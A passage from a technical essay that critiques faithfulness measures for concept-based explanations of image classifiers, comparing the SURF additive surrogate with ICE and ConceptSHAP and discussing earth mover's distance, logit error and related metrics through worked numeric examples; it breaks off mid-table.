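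Kumar and Ahuja object that this average uses only the best match and reveals little about errors in the output. The invented network supports their objection, because wheel and window each have a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the weight vector for "car" but together account for 5 of the car logit's 5.5 points.

### Errors on a single class

Kumar and Ahuja criticize the tests for ICE and ConceptSHAP because the tests score only one class, ignore the importances shown to the user, and use surrogates that perform computations the user doesn't see.

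The complaint about classes is accurate. ICE's relative error would give (3, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 0) the same score, even though only (4, 2, 0) reproduces the model's probabilities, because both are half a point off on the car logit and both rank "car" first.

But this complaint is a good reason to change the distance $d$, not the surrogate $s$, and it is unrelated to rebuilding the embedding. A rebuilt embedding produces a logit for every class, and a tester can compare as many of them as they like. KL divergence already covers all classes, although it gives little weight to those the model considers unlikely.

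### Importances that the test never uses

The tests for ICE and ConceptSHAP would give the same result if someone replaced the importances with random numbers. Yeh and colleagues define completeness as a property of a set of concepts, and a test of whether the concepts are sufficient doesn't need importances. However, a high completeness score doesn't show that the whole explanation is faithful, because the user sees the importances too.

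The film reviews are an example of this gap. One of the four concepts covers harsh words such as "worst" and "awful", and another covers milder negative words such as "not" and "even". ConceptSHAP rates the milder concept as more important, at 0.306 against 0.280. But when Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of each concept to the end of the test reviews, the harsh phrases lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and the milder ones only to 0.364.

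They suggest that the milder concept helps to detect weakly negative reviews, which are harder to explain. That may be right, since ConceptSHAP's importances measure contributions to completeness, not the effect of adding a phrase. But the completeness score can't show whether it is right, because the score would still be 0.97 if the two importances were swapped.

The complaint is weaker for ICE. At the last layer, its importances follow directly from the concept vectors and the class weights, so they don't need their own test. The omission matters more for methods such as CRAFT, which estimate importances separately.

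### Work that the user never sees

Kumar and Ahuja treat the surrogate as representing the reader's arithmetic, so they argue that an explanation with a complicated surrogate only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

ConceptSHAP's trained function $g$ is open to this objection. Suppose that in the training images, the third number of the embedding, which neither concept covers, is always about a third of the wheel score. A $g$ trained on the outputs could learn to compensate by raising the wheel score from 3 to 4. The surrogate would then give "car" its correct probability of 0.72, while a user working from the stated scores of 3 and 2 would get 0.62. The explanation would do better on the test because of a correction made by $g$.

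The function $g$ could also rely on coincidental correlations in the training data. If every car in the training set stood on a road, $g$ could rebuild the wheels from a concept for "road", and completeness would be high even if the network didn't use roads. The score measures whether the information is present, regardless of whether the network uses it.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the point precisely for a model with two possible answers and a single concept that is either present or absent. If $c$ and $h$ take the values +1 and −1 for the concept and the model's answer, the main term of the completeness score is

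$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell)$$

Suppose half the images contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 10% of the others. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so $S$ is 0.9. If stripes counted against "zebra" instead, with the two percentages swapped, $S$ would still be 0.9 because of the absolute value. In training, $g$ learns whether the concept counts for or against the class, so the test doesn't check whether the user has been told the right direction.

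Yeh and colleagues keep the model's upper layers fixed partly so that the score reflects the model's own architecture and parameters. This is a weak constraint at the last layer. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, but there are only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so unless some class weight vectors are linear combinations of others, any set of logits has an embedding that produces it. A sufficiently flexible $g$ can output that embedding.

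A surrogate from another line of work seems at first to show that extra complexity improves accuracy. *Explain Any Concept*, by Sun, Ma and colleagues, treats each segment that the Segment Anything Model finds in an image as a concept. It calculates the segments' Shapley values, which requires predictions for a great many combinations of visible and masked segments. Doing this with the original ResNet-50 took more than 24 hours for one image, so the method trains a surrogate for each image. In the surrogate, a small network turns the list of visible segments into an embedding, and a frozen copy of the model's final layer turns the embedding into a prediction.

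| Surrogate | Insertion score, ImageNet | Insertion score, COCO | Seconds per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the model's final layer | 81.78 | 87.08 | 245 |
| plain linear model | 78.11 | 74.86 | 36 |
| same design, final layer not shared | 50.40 | 42.86 | 288 |

The insertion score measures how quickly the model's prediction recovers as the most important segments are revealed. It evaluates the final ranking of segments, not how closely the surrogate matches the model, so it does not directly test Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a linear surrogate oversimplifies the model. They also describe their own surrogate's training as "a simple linear neural network learning scheme". If the trained part is linear, the logits are a linear function of the segments, as they are in the plain linear model. The improvement must then come from something other than greater complexity.

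*Beyond Pixels* (2024), an outside comparison, found little difference between Explain Any Concept and five versions of LIME, a method that fits a linear surrogate to each image. It tested them on 50 images with two checks of correctness, one using a random model and the other a random explanation. Explain Any Concept scored 45 on the first check and 48 on the second, while the versions of LIME scored 40 to 46 and 44 to 49.

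The complaint about hidden computation mostly does not apply to ICE at the last layer. In their March 2026 version, Kumar and Ahuja count the operations needed to get from concept scores to logits when each class has one concept: 205 million for ConceptSHAP's surrogate, 614,000 for ICE's and 200 for a simple weighted sum. But multiplying ICE's concept vectors by the class weight vectors once, in advance, leaves only the same 200-operation weighted sum. Rebuilding the embedding and adding up contributions give identical logits here, provided that the importances are those products.

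*CFM* (2026), a vision model that includes a sparse autoencoder, uses this shortcut to explain how it labels the parts of an image. A concept's contribution to a label is its activation multiplied by the cosine similarity between the concept's decoder vector and the label's text embedding. A user can follow each contribution directly, with no trained network between the concept and the label.

At earlier layers, the rest of the network turns the rebuilt embedding into a prediction through many non-linear steps that no user could carry out. The main advantage of rebuilding the embedding is that it can be tested at any layer, but at these layers a good result shows only that the concepts carry enough information, not how they lead to the answer.

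Gao and colleagues propose a stricter test that reveals some of the hidden computation. They use explanations of the concepts to simulate the autoencoder's scores and then measure the downstream loss, so information missing from the explanations worsens the result. This checks whether people can understand the concept scores, but the rest of the computation, in the layers above, remains hidden.

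## The view that the output should follow from the concepts by simple addition

An explanation such as "car, because of the wheel and the window" suggests that the two reasons add up to the answer. Kumar and Ahuja take this literally. Their surrogate multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the products, and they compare the total with the model's logit.

Additive explanations are older than concept methods. *Faithful to What?* (2025) traces the use of simple surrogates for complex models back to the 1990s, and its more recent examples include LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from the input features. LIME fits its surrogate to the network's outputs, whereas SURF has no fitting step. Every number in SURF's sum comes from the explanation, so no trained part can compensate for a bad explanation or make a good one look worse.

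### Three requirements

Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible and to use every part of the explanation, and they want the comparison to cover all the model's outputs.

The surrogate is meant to be simple because it represents the arithmetic a reader would do with the concepts. But simplicity isn't enough. A surrogate that picked the class with the largest concept score would be simpler than a sum, but it could mispredict the network's output even when the explanation was perfect. The better argument for the sum is that it is simple and still gives a perfect explanation a perfect faithfulness score, since the network's last layer is itself a sum.

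A surrogate that uses every part of the explanation can detect wrong importances as well as wrong concepts. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in Caltech-101. They copied an explanation from the network's own last layer, which makes it perfect by construction, and then replaced only the importances with random numbers. Top-1 agreement fell from 100% to 76.7% with the additive surrogate but stayed at 100% with ICE's surrogate, which never uses the importances. The direction of both results follows from the formulas, but the size of the gap shows how much a test can miss if it ignores importances.

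This requirement makes a single score mix two kinds of error, since a bad result can come from concepts that miss what the network uses or from bad importance weights on good concepts. The April 2025 version partly separates the two by refitting those weights while keeping the concepts fixed.

The formal definition of faithfulness requires covering all outputs, which also makes the measure usable beyond ordinary classification. Kumar and Ahuja apply the same sum to a network that marks which attributes a face has, using one sum per attribute, and to a network that estimates a person's age, using a single sum.

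### Deriving the surrogate from the last layer

Any vector is a direction of length 1 multiplied by a length. Apply this to the class weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, leaving out the bias for now, and the logit becomes

$$y_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} = \|\mathbf{w}_i\| \left( \frac{\mathbf{w}_i}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|} \cdot \mathbf{h} \right) = \alpha_i \, (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})$$

The last layer now has the form of a concept explanation with one concept per class. The direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the concept vector, its dot product with the embedding is the concept score, and the length $\alpha_i$ is the concept importance. For the car photograph in the invented network, whose embedding is (3, 2, 1), the calculation for two of the classes is as follows.

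| Class | Class weight vector | Direction | Concept score | Importance | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 3.67 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| bicycle | (1, −1, 0.5) | (0.67, −0.67, 0.33) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

This explanation is perfectly faithful but almost useless, because nobody can recognise "the car direction" as a feature. *FaCT* (2025), which introduces a network with built-in concept explanations, also acknowledges that a faithful explanation may use concepts people can't interpret.

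To get a surrogate for explanations that people might want to read, Kumar and Ahuja keep the form of the sum and substitute the explanation's own concepts and importances:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k} \, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the score of the $k$-th concept for class $i$, computed however the method computes it, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance. In their test of the explanation copied from the network's last layer, they also add the model's own bias for each class. With wheel and window as the two concepts, the same two classes give:

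| Class | Wheel (score 3) | Window (score 2) | Surrogate logit | Model logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| bicycle | 3 × 1 | 2 × (−1) | 1 | 1.5 |

Both surrogate logits are half a point too low because of the residual. The gap between them is still 4, so if these were the only two classes, "car" would get its correct probability of 0.98. Suppose the explanation wrongly gave window an importance of 0 for "bicycle". The bicycle logit would rise to 3 and the car probability would fall to 0.88, even though all the importances for "car" were correct. Testing only the car logit would not reveal the mistake.

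### The April 2025 version and the position of concepts

The first form of the surrogate also took account of where in the image a concept appears. For their main experiments in April 2025, Kumar, Ahuja and Dalal removed the step in ResNet-50 that averages the embeddings over the picture. The final layer then had separate weights for each position, so a wheel at the bottom of the picture could count for more than a wheel at the top. Their surrogate was

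$$\hat{y}_i = b_i + \sum_{j} \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k} \, (\mathbf{h}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_{i,k}) \, s_{i,k,j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the embedding at position $j$ and $s_{i,k,j}$ is how strongly class $i$ expects concept $k$ there. For each concept these expectations are never negative and add up to 1 over all positions.

Suppose a picture has just two positions, top and bottom, and the explanation for "car" gives wheels a weight of 0.9 at the bottom and 0.1 at the top. If the wheel concept has an importance of 1 and scores 3 at the bottom and 0 at the top, it adds 2.7 to the car logit. If the picture is turned upside down, it adds only 0.3.

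The derivation works as before, except that the layer now has one weight vector per class and position. An explanation can match the layer exactly with one concept per position, each expected only at that position. An EfficientNet, another image network altered in the same way, has 49 positions, so each method had to find 49 concepts for every class.

They illustrate the idea with a photograph of a face. The mouth, chin and neck contributed most to the "face" logit. When they flipped the photograph vertically, the network still classified it as a face, but with less confidence. The mouth, chin and neck now lowered the logit, while the forehead and hairline raised it. Explanations without information about position reproduced the prediction for the flipped picture poorly, and adding that information helped. This single example shows why a network without averaging needs the extra term.

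The later versions of the paper drop the spatial term and study networks at a point where each image has a single embedding, so a concept no longer has a position. The April version already leaves it out for the unmodified ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer. The simpler surrogate is easier to defend as something a person could work through. But the main April scores are for an altered network, so they aren't directly comparable with later scores.

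### What the sum shares with rebuilding the embedding

At the last layer, rebuilding the embedding can give the same logits as adding up contributions, as in the case of ICE. The following derivation of when this holds uses the formulas of the two surrogates and does not come from Kumar and Ahuja.

Multiply each concept vector by its score and add up the results to get the rebuilt embedding, $\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_k p_k \mathbf{v}_k$. Then apply the class weight vector:

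$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_{k} p_k \, (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k)$$

This is SURF's sum with $\alpha_{i,k} = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$. Both surrogates are linear in the concept scores and differ only in where the importances come from, which is the model's weights for reconstruction and the explanation for SURF.

At this layer, the two views therefore disagree only about whether a test should check the importances that the user sees.

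Kumar and Ahuja claim that the sum has a further advantage because it needs only the concepts that matter for the prediction, while reconstruction also needs concepts that merely describe the image. This is true if the test measures how well the embedding is rebuilt, but not if it compares outputs, because the last layer discards any part of the embedding that doesn't affect the logits. The explanation copied from the network's own weights had only one concept per class, which can't come close to rebuilding an embedding of 2,048 numbers, yet ICE's surrogate reproduced the model perfectly from it.

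A real difference appears when concepts overlap. An example is the window vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaned towards wheel in the discussion of deletion. Some methods, including ConceptSHAP in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, score a concept by taking the dot product of the embedding and the concept vector. The car's embedding then scores 3 for wheel and 3.4 for window, which counts part of the wheel twice.

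| Importances for "car" | Wheel | Window | Surrogate logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dot products with the class weight vector | 1 | 1.4 | 3 × 1 + 3.4 × 1.4 = 7.76 |
| corrected for the overlap | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3 × 0.25 + 3.4 × 1.25 = 5 |

The second row recovers the 5 points that wheel and window really contribute, and it would do so for any image. The reason is visible if we rewrite the surrogate for scores of this kind:

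$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k} \, (\mathbf{v}_{i,k} \cdot \mathbf{h}) = \Big( \sum_k \alpha_{i,k} \mathbf{v}_{i,k} \Big) \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The sum matches the model on every possible embedding only if the concept vectors, multiplied by their importances, add up to the class weight vector. In the example, 0.25 times wheel plus 1.25 times window gives (1, 1, 0), which is the car's weight vector with its third number set to zero. With scores of this kind, an explanation has to rebuild the model's weights rather than the embedding. The dot product of the concept vector and the class weight vector is therefore the right importance when the scores are amounts that add up to the embedding, or when the concepts are perpendicular, but not in general.

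### Importances that were never meant as weights

The most serious objection to SURF is that the sum is only meaningful if an importance of 1 means that each point of concept score adds one point to the logit, and many methods define importance differently. Kumar and Ahuja describe the importances they fed into the surrogate as follows.

| Method | Source of the importances | What such a number measures |
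|---|---|---|
| MCD | dot product of concept vector and class weight vector | points of logit per point of concept score |
| ICE | TCAV | share of images whose logit rises when the concept grows stronger |
| CRAFT | Sobol indices | share of the variation in the output |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values | contribution to the completeness score |

Only MCD's importances are clearly in the units that the surrogate needs. Kumar and Ahuja chose these units themselves, explaining that the choice relates directly to how MCD defines relevance and lets the surrogate reproduce the output faithfully. This is a reasonable way to implement MCD, but it gives the method an advantage over CRAFT that is unrelated to the concepts it found.

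The invented network shows how much harm the wrong units can do. In a linear layer, if CRAFT's random scaling treats all concepts alike, each concept's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its contribution. Wheel and window contribute 3 and 2 to the car logit, so their Sobol indices are 9/13 and 4/13, or 0.69 and 0.31. They contribute 3 and −2 to the bicycle logit, and because squaring removes the minus sign, the indices are again 0.69 and 0.31. The surrogate therefore gives both classes the same logit:

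$$3 \times 0.69 + 2 \times 0.31 = 2.69$$

The model scores "car" 4 points above "bicycle", but the surrogate scores them equally. The concepts are fine, and the Sobol indices are correct as shares of variation. But the indices don't show whether a concept counts for or against a class, and because they add up to 1 for each class here, they don't show how large the logit is.

ICE's entry in the table is puzzling because Zhang and colleagues use dot products. TCAV's all-or-nothing shares at the last layer would also make very crude weights. Kumar and Ahuja name ICE and MCD as the only two methods they tested whose importances satisfy a completeness criterion based on logits, and that fits dot products but not shares of images. The two descriptions agree only if "TCAV" here refers to the size of the effect on the logit, so interpreting ICE's scores would require checking the code.

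Kumar and Ahuja implicitly answer the objection by treating the mismatch of units as a fault in the explanation. When they explain the poor results, they list the lack of a logit-based completeness criterion as one of two reasons why existing explanations are unfaithful, and conclude that the importances don't reflect the concepts' effect on the output.

Whether SURF's test is fair depends on what the user is told. If an interface shows "window: 0.31" beside a concept score and invites the user to combine them, the user will get the wrong answer, and the explanation deserves the penalty. If the interface presents the importances as a ranking, SURF tests them for a use that wasn't intended. A deletion test is then more suitable because it uses only the order. A high SURF error for CRAFT is good evidence that users shouldn't add up its importances, but much weaker evidence that its concepts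 or ranking are wrong.

If a method's importances were all too small by the same factor, then ignoring the biases, the surrogate's logits would shrink by that factor and the classes would stay in the right order. This difference in scale would be easy to recognise, because the logit error would be large but top-1 agreement would be high. A lost sign, or a scale that differs between classes, can change the order of the classes, as in the Sobol example.

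### Whether anyone does the sum

People don't work through an explanation in full. In their later benchmark on Caltech-101, Kumar and Ahuja give most methods five concepts per class. With 101 classes, that makes 505 products, or 1,010 operations by their count of one multiplication and one addition per concept and class. To argue for explanations with few concepts, they cite research on how few items people can hold in working memory. That research is also evidence against the idea that people carry out this sum.

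The sum is easier to defend as a check on what a user could work out. Each class has its own sum, so a user who wonders why the network answered "car" and not "bicycle" needs only the five products for each. ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate doesn't separate by class. Testing all 101 classes checks that such a comparison would be correct for any two of them. This defense doesn't require anyone to do the whole sum, but it also means that SURF reveals little about what people actually conclude from an explanation, since many may look only at the top one or two concepts.

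The number of different concepts is a separate burden. A method that finds five new concepts for every class gives users up to 505 to learn. ConceptSHAP instead finds one pool of concepts for all classes (100 in Kumar and Ahuja's experiments) and selects the five most important for each class. *FaCT* also shares its concepts across classes. Sharing leaves users with fewer concepts to learn, but it doesn't shorten the sum for each class.

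### Why the sum stops at the last layer

Kumar and Ahuja apply SURF only to the final linear layer. They explain that earlier concept methods and measures also work there, and that it is the layer where a linear surrogate can completely represent the model's computation.

The second reason is stronger, and *Faithful to What?* helps to explain why. It defines a linearity score for a whole network, which is the $R^2$ between the network's predictions and those of a linear surrogate trained to mimic them. If the score is low, even the best linear surrogate approximates the network poorly, and the error comes from the choice of a linear surrogate. The logits are an exactly linear function of the last embedding, so a suitable linear surrogate would score 1 there. Any error SURF finds in that step must come from the concepts, their scores or their importances.

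This guarantee does not hold at earlier layers, as Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example showed. To keep it, SURF checks only the step from the final embedding to the answer, which comes after most of the network's computation.

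## Earth mover's distance as the measure of disagreement

SURF's surrogate gives every class a logit, but the definition of faithfulness also requires a distance $d$ between the surrogate's output and the model's. Kumar and Ahuja use earth mover's distance (EMD) to compare the softmax probabilities, and logit error, the average absolute difference, to compare the logits.

### The least work that turns one distribution into another

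Think of the model's probabilities as piles of earth, one pile per class, and of the surrogate's probabilities as the piles we want to end up with. A transport plan lists the amount $f_{ij}$ to move from class $i$ to class $j$, and a cost $c_{ij}$ sets the price of moving one unit between them. EMD is the price of the cheapest plan:

$$\text{EMD}(p, \hat p) = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, c_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = \hat p_j$$

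The two conditions require the plan to use up each of the model's piles and build each of the surrogate's. When the costs are distances, mathematicians also call the earth mover's distance the Wasserstein distance.

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) developed the measure for image search in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, and they credit Peleg, Werman and Rom with first proposing the idea for vision problems. It suits image search because small shifts between distributions add little to the distance. If one photograph is slightly brighter than another, many of its pixels fall into the next bin of a brightness histogram. Comparing the histograms one bin at a time would make the photographs look very different, but EMD stays small because the pixels only have to move one bin along. The original measure can also compare distributions with different total weights,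 according to a slide titled *The Earth Mover's Distance*. Class probabilities don't need this because they always add up to 1.

### Equal costs give total variation distance

Kumar and Ahuja treat every two different classes as equally far apart. If that distance is 1, and the distance from a class to itself is 0, then the total distance for a plan, weighted by the probability moved, equals the amount of probability it moves.

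The cheapest plan leaves as much in place as possible. Class $i$ starts with $p_i$ and must end with $\hat p_i$, so the most that can stay there is the smaller of the two. Some classes have too much, and the plan has to move all of that excess to the classes that have too little. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each is half of the summed absolute differences:

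$$\text{EMD}(p, \hat p) = \sum_{i:\, p_i > \hat p_i} (p_i - \hat p_i) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

This quantity is the total variation distance. SURF averages it over the test images.

For the car photograph in the invented network, the model assigns car, bus and bicycle probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, to three decimal places, and the explanation assigns 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011. The optimal plan moves 0.106 from car to bus and 0.002 from bicycle to bus, so the EMD is 0.108.

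The score lies between 0 and 1. An EMD of 0.2 means that a fifth of the probability has to move to make the two outputs match. The EMD also limits how much the surrogate and the model can differ in the total probability they give to any group of classes. If the EMD is 0.2 and the model gives "some kind of vehicle" a probability of 0.7, the surrogate's probability for it must be between 0.5 and 0.9.

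An average EMD over images is harder to interpret than the EMD for a single image, because a mean of 0.2 could come from an EMD of 0.2 on every image, or from complete disagreement on a fifth of the images and perfect agreement on the rest. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead uses the root-mean-square error between model and surrogate probabilities over 50,000 synthetic samples, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 0.2 on every sample give a root mean square of 0.2, but errors of 1 on a fifth of the samples and none on the rest give 0.45.

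### What a constant cost gives up

*Perceptual Metrics for Image Database Navigation*, a book by Rubner and Tomasi, separates bin-by-bin measures from cross-bin measures, which account for how similar different bins are. EMD is useful in image search because it works across bins. If every pair of different bins is the same distance apart, EMD becomes a bin-by-bin measure, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as confusing a dog with a lorry. "Total variation distance" would be a more informative name for what SURF computes.

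Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to husky, 0.1 to malamute (a similar-looking breed) and 0.1 to lorry. If moving probability between classes is weighted by how dissimilar they are, the weight might be 0.1 between the two breeds and 1 between either breed and a lorry.

| Surrogate's husky, malamute, lorry | EMD, constant cost | EMD, similarity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
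| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |

The similarity cost separates the surrogates in the top two rows, which score the same under the constant cost. But it also gives a good score of 0.07 to the surrogate in the bottom row, which gets the breed wrong. The surrogate in the middle row still predicts "husky" but scores 0.2, nearly three times as bad.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. Breeds may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a network can tell animals from vehicles, but they do matter to someone who asks why it classified an image as "husky" and not "malamute", and a similarity cost puts only a small penalty on confusing the two. The constant cost seems the better default for measuring faithfulness, because the aim is to reproduce the model's output, including its fine distinctions. A similarity cost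 also requires someone to decide how similar each pair of classes is, and the score would change with that decision. With unequal costs the simple formula no longer holds, so a computer has to search for the lowest-cost plan for every image. Still, a second score with a similarity cost would help to show whether an explanation's errors are near misses.

Some work on explanations uses costs that depend on content, but to compare generated text and images rather than class probabilities. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) compares text outputs with word mover's distance, a form of EMD in which moving between two words costs more the further apart their embeddings are. For image editing, it uses Wasserstein distance over embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance as one way to define which altered images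 are close to the original.

### Why SURF also reports logit error

Logit error is the mean absolute difference between the model's logits $y_i$ and the surrogate's $\hat y_i$, over all $C$ classes and all images in the test set $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|\,C} \sum_{X \in \mathcal{V}} \sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|$$

Kumar and Ahuja argue that each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Logits have no fixed scale and vary greatly between models, so it's hard to say whether an error of 1.5 is large. Averaging over all classes also dilutes the error on the predicted class. EMD has a fixed scale and gives the most weight to likely classes, but that weighting means it can miss large errors on unlikely ones.

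For example, a model with logits (6, 2, 1) assigns probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. One surrogate shrinks the gaps between the logits and another widens them.

| Surrogate | Logits | Probability of top class | EMD | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compressed | (3, 1, 0.5) | 0.821 | 0.154 | 1.5 |
| stretched | (6, −4, −5) | 0.9999 | 0.024 | 4 |

Both surrogates keep the classes in the right order. The stretched surrogate is about six times better by EMD, but the compressed surrogate is better by logit error. The stretched surrogate puts two of the three logits 6 points too low, but those two classes had only 0.024 of the probability between them, so losing almost all of it adds little to the EMD.

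Kumar and Ahuja give a real example of the same conflict in their October 2025 version. They gave ConceptSHAP's surrogate an explanation with random concepts and random importances for a ResNet-50 with 101 classes. They trained the surrogate in two ways, minimising either cross-entropy, which compares probabilities, or the absolute error between logits, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Trained to match | EMD | Logit error | Top-1 agreement | Rank correlation |
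|---|---|---|---|---|
| probabilities | 0.249 | 14.9 | 86.9% | 0.42 |
| logits | 0.853 | 0.729 | 7.7% | 0.53 |

Each surrogate does well on the measure closest to its training target and badly on the other. With random explanations, SURF's own surrogate had an EMD of 0.864 and a logit error of 1.70. The surrogate trained on logits has less than half that logit error, but its EMD is hardly lower. If SURF reported only one of the two distances, a method could improve its score by reducing that distance and neglecting the other.

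Kumar and Ahuja therefore require a faithful explanation to have both a low EMD and a low logit error. This rule identifies explanations that do well on only one measure, but it doesn't rank every pair. For example, it doesn't rank the compressed surrogate against the stretched one, because each is better on a different measure.

### A constant added to every logit

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so a surrogate that returned (16, 12, 11) for the model above would have an EMD of zero but a logit error of 10. That error is a poor reason to call an explanation unfaithful, since the surrogate would still compare any two classes correctly.

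The April 2025 version of the paper corrects for this by removing the part of the logit error that has no effect on the prediction. Kumar, Ahuja and Dalal find the shift that minimises the logit error over the training images, then add it to the surrogate's logits on the test images. The EMD stays the same. For the single image above, the best shift for the compressed surrogate is +1, which reduces its logit error from 1.5 to 0.83. For the stretched surrogate it is +6, which reduces the error from 4 to 2.

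Fitting one shift to the whole training set is only a partial correction, because shifts that leave the softmax output unchanged can vary from image to image. It is still better than no correction, and the March 2026 version doesn't describe one, so a high logit error in that version could come partly from a harmless shift. When the EMD is also high, such a shift can't be the whole explanation.

### Four other ways to compare outputs

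The main alternatives are top-1 agreement, rank correlation, true-class error and KL divergence. The compressed and stretched surrogates show how these differ from SURF's two measures.

| Measure | Compressed (3, 1, 0.5) | Stretched (6, −4, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| top-1 agreement | 100% | 100% |
| rank correlation | 1 | 1 |
| relative error on the true class | 50% | 0% |
| KL divergence | 0.120 | 0.122 |

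**Rank correlation** compares how the model and the surrogate order the classes. Kumar and Ahuja report it beside EMD because it responds to small changes that reorder the classes, but they note that it ignores magnitudes. Both surrogates here score a perfect 1. When there are many classes, the order of the unlikely ones dominates the result. Suppose a surrogate for 101 classes always gets the top class right but puts the other 100 in random order. Its expected rank correlation is only about 0.03. If the model gave those 100 classes a total probability of 0.11 and the surrogate only shuffled their probabilities, the EMD would be at most 0.11.

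Zhang and colleagues designed an evaluation for ICE that measures the relative error on the true class. This measure gives the stretched surrogate a perfect score if the model's top class is the correct one. It also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, although softmax ignores such a shift. Adding 10 to every logit of both the model and the compressed surrogate would lower the relative error from 3/6 to 3/16 without changing any prediction. Kumar and Ahuja found a case in which this measure ranked two surrogates in the opposite order to overall logit error. When they gave ConceptSHAP's surrogate the perfect explanation, training it on logits instead of probabilities halved the overall logit error from 1.72 to 0.86, but raised the relative error on the true class from 0.94 to 1.34.

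KL divergence, which also covers every class, is a stronger alternative. It compares probabilities by their ratio, so it rates the compressed and stretched surrogates as almost equally bad. The stretched surrogate moves very little probability, but it makes the two unlikely classes hundreds of times less likely than the model does, and KL penalizes this. That sensitivity may be useful to someone who cares about rare outcomes.

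KL's disadvantage is that it has no upper limit. If a model gives a class a probability of 1% and the surrogate gives it $e^{-100}$, the EMD is 0.01 but the KL divergence is 0.94. Lowering that logit by another 100 would add about 1 to the KL divergence and nothing noticeable to the EMD. KL also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the model and the surrogate changes the values in the table to 0.219 for the compressed surrogate and 0.024 for the stretched one, so the compressed surrogate becomes nine times worse.

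By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small EMD, but the converse doesn't hold. EMD is easier to interpret for a single explanation because it is an amount of probability. SURF also reports logit error, which can catch the errors on unlikely classes that KL would reveal.

### When the top class cannot change

Top-1 agreement is the easiest measure to understand, but it doesn't measure confidence or how the other classes are scored. Kumar and Ahuja say it is misleading for the surrogate trained on probabilities from random concepts, which agreed with the model on 86.9% of images. They say the EMD in particular reveals how badly that surrogate reproduced the rest of the output. The logit error of 14.9 seems to be stronger evidence than the EMD of 0.249, because about half of that EMD could come from the 13.1%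 of images where the surrogate chose a different class from the model, if the model was confident on those images.

A low enough EMD does guarantee agreement on the top class. Suppose that on one image the model's highest probability is $p_a$, its second highest is $p_b$ and the EMD is $\varepsilon$. With a constant cost, $\varepsilon$ is the total amount of probability that moves, so no class can gain or lose more than $\varepsilon$. The surrogate's probability for class $a$ is then at least $p_a - \varepsilon$, and its probability for any other class is at most $p_b + \varepsilon$. Class $a$ stays ahead of every other class by at least

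$$(p_a - \varepsilon) - (p_b + \varepsilon) = (p_a - p_b) - 2\varepsilon$$

This is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between $p_a$ and $p_b$, so the top class can't change. The limit can't be higher, because moving half the gap from $a$ to $b$ produces a tie.

For the car photograph, the explanation's EMD of 0.108 is less than half the gap between car and bus (0.456 / 2 = 0.228), so we know without looking at the surrogate's logits that it also predicts "car". The guarantee fails if the cost depends on similarity. In the dog example, the surrogate that predicted "malamute" had an EMD of only 0.07 under the similarity cost, while half the gap was 0.35.

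The proof applies to one image at a time, but it also implies that the average EMD limits how often the top class can change. Suppose the model gives its top class a probability of at least 0.89 on every test image. The second class then has at most 0.11, so half the gap is at least 0.39. Any image on which the top class changes must have an EMD of at least 0.39, so if the average EMD is 0.05, the top class can change on at most 0.05/0.39, or about 13%, of the images.

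A surrogate can choose the right class on every image and still have an EMD close to the worst possible value.

### The effect of scale and confidence

The scale of the logits determines how concentrated the probabilities are, so EMD is very sensitive to errors in the scale of a surrogate's logits, even when their pattern is right. As an invented example, suppose a model with 101 classes has a top logit of 6.70 and all other logits are 0. It gives the top class a probability of 0.89 and divides the remaining 0.11 equally among the others. The surrogate's logits are the model's logits multiplied by a constant factor.

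| Factor | Surrogate's top probability | EMD | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9998 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
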